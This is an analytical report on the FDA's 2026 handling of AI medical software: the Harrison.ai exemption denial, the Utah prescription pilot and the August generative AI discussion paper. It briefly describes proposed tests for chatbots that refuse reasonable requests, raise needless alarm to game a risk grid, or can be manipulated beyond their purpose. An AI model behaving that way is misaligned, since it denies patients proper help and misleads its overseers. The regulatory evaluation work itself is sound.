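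The number of guidance documents is a poor measure of deregulation, because agencies use some of them to promise leniency. If the FDA withdrew its wellness guidance without replacing it, the makers of blood pressure wristbands would lose the written policy that protects them.

### The FDA rejects an exemption for radiology AI

Three months after the CES announcement, the FDA rejected a closely watched petition for a further exemption. Harrison.ai, which develops AI to help radiologists read scans, had filed it in October 2025. The FDA's notice, *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025), describes a partial exemption from 510(k) review for software that detects or diagnoses findings on scans and software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans.

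Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, a STAT newsletter, explains that the exemption would have let a manufacturer with clearance for one device in a category sell others of that kind without a new submission. The manufacturer would have had to meet other conditions, including a plan to monitor each product's performance after sale. Harrison.ai reasoned that a company that had put one product through review had shown it could be trusted with similar ones.

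Aguilar counts six categories of device, while Carey counts four types in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The figures are compatible because the four types contain six of the product codes the FDA uses to sort devices.

The FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter on 1 April 2026. It answered the company's arguments one by one.

| The petition's argument | The FDA's answer |
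|---|---|
| A company with one clearance has shown that it can develop such software well | The clearance covers one product. It does not show that the company is proficient in the process or will follow it next time |
| The device types can share one exemption | Software that finds a suspicious spot needs different tests from software that scores a spot the user has marked |
| A monitoring plan can manage the remaining risk | The manufacturer would decide what the risk required, and the FDA would have no way to evaluate the plan |
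| Radiologists readily notice changes that make the software less safe or effective | Nobody may know the right answer before the software's mistake leads to a misdiagnosis. After a screening mammogram, finding out may take a biopsy |
| Few adverse events involve these devices | Adverse event reports do not capture failures such as false positives, and FDA review may have helped to keep the number low |

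According to Carey, the FDA also considered all the submissions it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each one on hold before clearance, partly because the performance tests or their results were deficient. Many came from companies that already had authorisation for similar software.

These holds help show what premarket review does, because reviewers asked for better evidence before patients were exposed. They do not show that the software was dangerous, since a hold means the company has to answer the FDA's questions. One product code also may not be typical.

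The letter is hard to reconcile with Makary's argument that the FDA should trust clinicians, because his agency was now arguing that even radiologists cannot be relied on to notice when the software is wrong. The FDA can partly defend the difference in treatment, since a doctor can compare an antibiotic recommendation with a published guideline but may need a biopsy to check a mammogram. That defence does not work for risk scores, which clinicians usually can't check either, yet the January policy covers some of them.

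The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. Under such a plan, the FDA reviews a set of future updates in advance, and the company can then make them without a new submission. This saves time on products the FDA has already reviewed but keeps the agency involved from the start.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that Harrison.ai's petition drew more than 45 public comments. Most of the commenters opposed it, according to Carey. In its reply to the decision, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai wrote that its goal "was never to reduce safeguards". It also said commenters broadly agreed that American patients were worse off because of a gap between the United States and other countries. The radiologists' society RSNA agreed that the petition identified legitimate challenges but called the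 exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful".

Two former senior FDA officials had helped draft Harrison.ai's petition, and Aguilar noted that the new head of the FDA's digital health centre had once worked for one of the company's subsidiaries. Despite these connections, the agency accepted none of the proposed exemption, though some observers had expected it to accept part.

### New rules for heart software

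Most of what the FDA's September 2026 order on heart software settled was already in force, so the order is less a sign of strictness than it seems. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, explains that it puts "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" in Class II, the middle risk class. Class II devices must usually meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The order took effect on 11 September, but the classification has applied since 3 August 2023, when Biden was president.

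The classification began with Viz HCM, Viz.ai's software for detecting signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Software of this type analyses physiological measurements from routine care and suggests one condition that may need follow-up, but it does not make the final diagnosis. The order may help Viz.ai's competitors, because a company with substantially equivalent software can use the existing class instead of asking the FDA to create one.

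The order shows which kind of software the FDA still regulates as a medical device. Viz HCM analyses electrocardiograms, so it fails criterion 1, while the heart tool in the January guidance uses only ordinary patient information. A doctor could see similar-looking alerts from both kinds of product, but the FDA requires special controls only for the kind that analyses electrocardiograms.

### Too little oversight or too much?

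Nonalgorithmic argues that the job of checking AI has moved from the government to health systems that may not be ready for it. ECRI had raised similar concerns about the January guidance, as had Goodman and Morgan.

Keith Dreyer and James Hillis, doctors who work on AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, think the FDA still holds AI back. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, they called the January changes "useful steps, but modest ones" and complained that the agency had not followed through on Makary's promise of a modern framework. They were particularly critical of the Harrison.ai decision, and they disclosed that they know the company through board service and joint research. Their evidence compares the products on sale in different countries:

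- In one review, 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States.
- Another review found 26 AI devices for digital pathology in Europe and Britain, of which the FDA had authorised one.
- DermaSensor, an AI device that helps primary care doctors detect skin cancer, was authorised in Europe and Australia three years earlier than in the United States.
- Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but has authorisation for only five in the United States.

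These comparisons show that American doctors have fewer products to choose from in some specialties, but not that the missing products work or that European patients are healthier for having them. Some companies may never have applied to the FDA. Companies can plainly get clearance in radiology, since Carey reports that the agency cleared at least 255 AI devices for the field in 2025.

The chest X-ray example is the most persuasive, because proving that the software works for 124 findings one at a time would be slow and expensive. But each extra finding adds another chance of a false alarm, so good results on five findings don't settle whether the full product is safe. Suppose the software wrongly reports each finding in 1% of healthy patients, and these errors are independent. About 5% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm with five findings, and about 71% would with 124.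 Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the true rates may be much lower.

Dreyer and Hillis say they want "better-calibrated oversight", not less of it. They compare AI to doctors, who need a licence to start work and are still assessed afterwards. They would combine premarket review with monitoring after sale. ECRI, which wants stricter rules, also sees value in monitoring products once patients are using them. The January policies do not require companies to do this monitoring.

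"Deregulation" fairly describes the January guidance and HTI-5, but it poorly describes the FDA's treatment of AI that reads scans. The FDA issued the January documents without first asking for comments. ONC took comments on HTI-5 and then dropped more than half of the removals it had proposed, and the FDA took comments on the Harrison.ai petition before denying it. These cases are too few to show that consultation explains the different outcomes, and ONC abolished the model card despite objections. But consultation gave opponents a chance to challenge the evidence before the agencies decided.

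### After Makary's resignation

Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026. AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (13 May 2026) describes an agenda centred on faster drug development, modernised reviews and new standards of evidence, in which digital health played a small part.

His departure did not cancel the January policies, because guidance stays in effect until the FDA revises or withdraws it. The agency relied on the new wellness guidance when it closed the WHOOP case in June, and the single-recommendation policy was still in place when the American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA in August.

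Makary's promise of a new AI framework was less secure, because he had announced it in a speech and the FDA had not published it when he left. The agency returned to part of that work in August with its discussion paper on generative AI.

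## How should the FDA treat chatbots and generative AI?

The FDA barely mentioned AI in its January guidance, and its new leniency on decision support covers only software that advises clinicians. Software that advises patients about a disease can still be a medical device. Yet Makary said in January that the agency would not take action against products like ChatGPT. The FDA did not start asking the public how to regulate generative AI devices until August, three months after he resigned.

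### Makary's remark about ChatGPT

In his television interview about the January changes, Makary discussed products that are "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google". "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, as quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Limits Regulations on Non-Medical Grade Wearable Fitness Devices* (2026). He said the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result, and would promote these products while guarding against "major safety concerns".

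In the interview, Makary was describing what he intended to enforce. Pharmaceutical Executive took his remarks as a comment on new guidance about "support tools such as Google and ChatGPT", but no such guidance exists, and the decision support document does not exempt software for patients. His stated intention gives a company even less protection than written enforcement discretion, because his successors can ignore an interview without revising any document.

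Whether a chatbot is a device depends on its intended use. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it sells a tool for every subject and that medicine is just one of them. But *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises a viewpoint in JAMA Internal Medicine which concluded that general-purpose language models used in medical practice probably meet the definition of a device, though they remain largely unregulated. The FDA acknowledged in an earlier briefing paper that it had "open questions" about regulating generative products that may fall within its jurisdiction.

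Makary was right that a single wrong answer is a poor reason to ban a product, since every diagnostic test is sometimes wrong. But device reviewers already accept some errors. They ask how often a product is wrong and what happens to patients when it is, and those questions apply to a chatbot too. "Simply providing information" is also a weak test of safety, because a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home would pass it.

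### ChatGPT Health and the Utah pilot

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health was one of two launches that commentators tied to the January announcement, although neither depended on the new guidance. It does not appear to have become a regulated product since. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". As long as the FDA does not treat ChatGPT Health as a device, device law does not require OpenAI to tell the agency about harmful answers, so the FDA would have to learn of a pattern of them from researchers, complaints or the press.

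MedTech Dive's statement needs qualifying because, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that includes a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, says the model handles the conversation while the product follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. Both accounts can be true if MedTech Dive meant products in which the generative AI makes the medical judgement.

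The other launch, Doctronic's pilot of $4 prescription renewals in Utah, has had more trouble this year. Utah was the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and by July the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The pilot seems to have continued. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described state regulators as letting algorithms handle routine renewals, and gave a severe shortage of clinicians as the reason.

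The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for a pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the FDA's restraint.

A renewal is an easier decision than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But renewing it can be dangerous if the patient's kidneys have since got worse or another doctor has added a medicine that interacts with it. Utah could test how well the software detects such changes by having doctors review a random sample of renewals and publishing how many they would have refused. The results would be better evidence than the price or the board's alarm.

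### What the FDA published in August

The FDA, by then led by acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, released its discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The agency linked the effort to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to get medical products to market faster. The paper is 30 pages long and contains 26 questions, according to Innolitics. The FDA traces it to a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, MedTech Dive reported.

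The FDA's web page introducing the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance, proposes no change of policy and takes no position on whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance at this point and warns that formal policy might be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

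### Step one: two axes of risk

The FDA starts by placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and has four levels:

- It gives non-directive information, such as a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- It gives information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
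- It takes action with full autonomy.

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), an FDA Law Blog article, compares this with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which considers both the probability and severity of harm. The less oversight a product has, the more likely a wrong output is to reach the patient.

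Innolitics reports FDA examples that show why both axes matter. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk. Advice about whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, is high-risk, even though it is also only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke patient.

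Several details of the FDA's approach would make the grid harder to game. The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. It would consider how a long conversation might realistically develop, because a chat that begins with general facts can drift into advice. It would also count unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a chatbot could not score well by telling every user to go to hospital. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that people without medical training are less able to recognise a mistake, so functions for patients might rank higher on the consequences axis.

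Makary proposed to leave products alone if they only provide information, whereas the August paper treats some information as dangerous enough to need strong evidence.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a symptom chatbot that his chest feels tight after climbing the stairs. The chatbot replies that a strained muscle is the most likely cause and that he should see his doctor if it hasn't improved in a week. This reply directs action because it effectively tells him not to go to hospital today. If he is having a heart attack, the consequences are severe, and no clinician sees the answer before he relies on it. The function therefore belongs near the top of the consequences axis and at the second level of independence. The same chatbot's advice on a rash would sit near the bottom of the consequences axis, so one product can occupy very different places on the grid.

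Suppose the maker of the antibiotic tool in the January guidance builds it with a language model. The tool also directs action, because it names one drug, but a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. A poor choice might mean a few more days of illness for a patient with a mild infection, but it could kill a patient with a penicillin allergy. The tool could therefore rank almost as high as the chatbot on the second axis, although the doctor has a chance to notice the allergy in the record.

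The two products might still face very different rules. If the antibiotic tool met all the other criteria, including independent review, the January policy would spare it from device requirements wherever it fell on the grid. The chatbot has no written exemption, only Makary's remark. Covington noted that the paper does not settle whether a particular generative function is a device, a question the firm considered critically important for many developers. The FDA accepts in the paper that some generative products may not be devices, but does not explain which. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) likewise notes that the FDA's paper matters only for functions that meet the definition of a device.

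Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites the cardiovascular risk score as the FDA paper's example of non-directive information. In January, the FDA treated a very similar score as a specific output that fails the third criterion for exempt software. The agency is lenient towards the score in both documents, but its reasons don't fit together well. If a risk score doesn't direct anyone, it is hard to see why it needs enforcement discretion.

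The grid would also apply to Doctronic if the FDA treated it as a device. Renewing a prescription without a doctor is autonomous action, the highest level of independence. The consequences would depend on the drug, so renewing a steroid cream and renewing a blood thinner would fall in different parts of the grid.

### Step two: testing competence

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to premarket evaluation. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as saying this is "inspired, at a high level," by how clinicians earn their credentials. Because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might type, the FDA would test a sample of the product's abilities, much as medical schools test students without covering every patient they might meet.

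The first part is benchmarking, which means running many standard tests without patients. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the underlying language model. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk.

| Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether it escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
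| Staying within its purpose | Whether users can manipulate it into going beyond that purpose, and whether it refuses reasonable requests |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and reasons not to give a treatment |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
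| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and automation bias |
| Consistency | Whether rewording or repeating a question changes the answer |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Whether it notices errors in the tools it uses and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

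Including automation bias is welcome because past reviews of AI devices rarely tested how people respond to the software. Dose checks would help catch errors like the one in Xu's fictional case, where a model recommends twice the right dose of a blood thinner.

In the paper, the FDA lists several known weaknesses of benchmarks. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test that appeared in its training data. Other tests have become too easy or do not represent real patients. The FDA would also expect whoever grades the answers, including a language model, to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model.

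The second part is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The company runs the software on past patients' records.
2. It runs the software during real care but hides the output from the people giving that care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians assess the software's handling of real cases.
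5. The company runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

A low-risk product might need only the first or second. Lenz found the methods reasonable and pointed out that the FDA already accepts similar ones for other devices. Lenz was less impressed by the vocabulary, since benchmarking and confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which device makers already do. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Companies normally derive that from a design specification, but Lenz noted that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose answers vary.

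The FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", which are very different standards. About half of clinicians do at least as well as the median, so a product could meet the median standard and still give worse advice than many patients now get. It might still be an improvement for someone who can't get an appointment. A popular chatbot may also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's blind spot endangers only that doctor's patients.

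### Step three: monitoring after sale

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency mentions three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift in performance. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

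Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the product at one time, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also thinks early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics sells help with this kind of testing, but its first argument is sound, especially when another company may change the product's underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential details of their models with the agency, although it recognises that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose".

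The trade's weakness is that patients use the product while it is being monitored. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations have about a 39% chance of finding an example, and would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If the service handles a million conversations a month, about 1,000 will include dangerous advice. A benchmark consisting only of emergencies could find the same fault faster and without endangering anyone, which is a good reason to keep requiring premarket tests for the most serious functions.

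The idea is also in tension with the FDA's April decision on Harrison.ai's radiology software. The agency refused to let monitoring plans replace review, partly because it would have no way to evaluate the plans. The August proposal differs because the FDA would still examine each product first. But Lenz thought monitoring requirements might need new legal authority, and noted that the FDA's device centre had long been reluctant to accept this trade in practice, although its earlier guidance allowed for it.

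### What the October comments asked for

The public had until 19 October to respond. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters. None of them had a formal opportunity to comment before the FDA issued the January guidance.

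Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on the last day (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation (*AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*).

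The providers' request in effect answers Makary, who in January wanted the FDA to trust clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. The providers' argument about expertise is strong, since a developer can run thousands of test cases before release. But providers also have an interest in moving responsibility elsewhere, and some checks have to happen locally because a developer can't see how a particular hospital has installed its product or whether the staff have time to read the output. The hospital association's request for a permanent exemption for single-recommendation software also works against the providers' aim.

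Business groups were more worried about the shape of the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes in principle but made several objections in its letter:

- The FDA should first decide whether a function meets the legal definition of a device, and should apply Congress's exclusions before it considers risk. Using generative AI should not settle the question by itself.
- The grid should guide how much evidence a company needs. It should not become a new system of device classes, which existing law already defines.
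- The line between "non-directive" and "action-directing" is unclear, so companies need objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine.
- Products for patients should not automatically rank as riskier. Software that gathers information for a later appointment differs from software that recommends changing a medicine now.
- The FDA should test specific tasks and avoid claims of general "competency", which might imply that a system has human-like abilities.

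The last objection is persuasive because a product that explains blood test results well may be poor at recognising a stroke, and an overall grade could hide that. The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds, because the FDA's ten elements already divide competence into parts and the agency would choose among them to suit each product. The Chamber's point about patients is weaker for chatbots that give immediate advice, because patients often decide what to do without first consulting a clinician.

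The Chamber also feared that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. Developers made the same complaint about the 2022 guidance, which gave them a reason to pad one recommendation with inferior alternatives. Both complaints reflected a desire for predictability. Lawyers asked in January what "clinically appropriate" and "time-critical" meant, and in October the Chamber asked the same about "action-directing".

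Even companies that gained from the January changes wanted more written policy on generative AI. Two months before CES, the Consumer Technology Association told Makary that providers and insurers were finding it harder to adopt and cover such tools because there were no standard ways to prove them accurate. It also said there were few established procedures for deciding who should monitor the tools and how. The industry might still oppose some monitoring rules. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and preferred to rely on existing quality rules, MedTech Dive reported.

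### Can the FDA regulate software that does a doctor's work?

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties, and they fear confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. If the FDA tests software the way a medical board tests doctors, critics could object that it has taken over the board's job.

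But the definition of a device makes no exception for articles that work without supervision. It would be odd for greater independence to exempt software from FDA oversight, since a doctor can catch the mistakes of a tool that only gives advice. The FDA can also borrow ideas from medical training without licensing anyone, because it would still be authorising a product for a stated use.

The fear of confusion is better supported. In Utah, state officials set aside the rules on prescribing, the state's medical board objected, and the FDA signalled that it would stay out. Each body could reasonably regard part of the problem as another's responsibility. The JAMA Internal Medicine viewpoint proposed a licensing system for AI, which might settle who is in charge but would probably require new legislation. Until then, the FDA could reduce the uncertainty by stating which autonomous functions it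 considers devices, which it can do without resolving every question about the practice of medicine.

### The FDA's plans for 2027

The FDA published its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2027 on 1 October 2026, before the comments were due. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities include draft guidance on generative AI. The agency also aims to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit for review and how they should manage those devices throughout their life. Its second-tier plans include final guidance on pulse oximeters, which ECRI cited as possibly less accurate for some groups of patients. The FDA accepted feedback on its priorities until 30 November.

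A draft within the year would be at the faster end of what Covington expected. However, the list only states what the FDA intends to do, and one of the documents on it is left over from the previous year. Even if the FDA meets its goal, a draft does not take effect, so companies that sell health chatbots may have no final FDA policy on generative AI through all of 2027.
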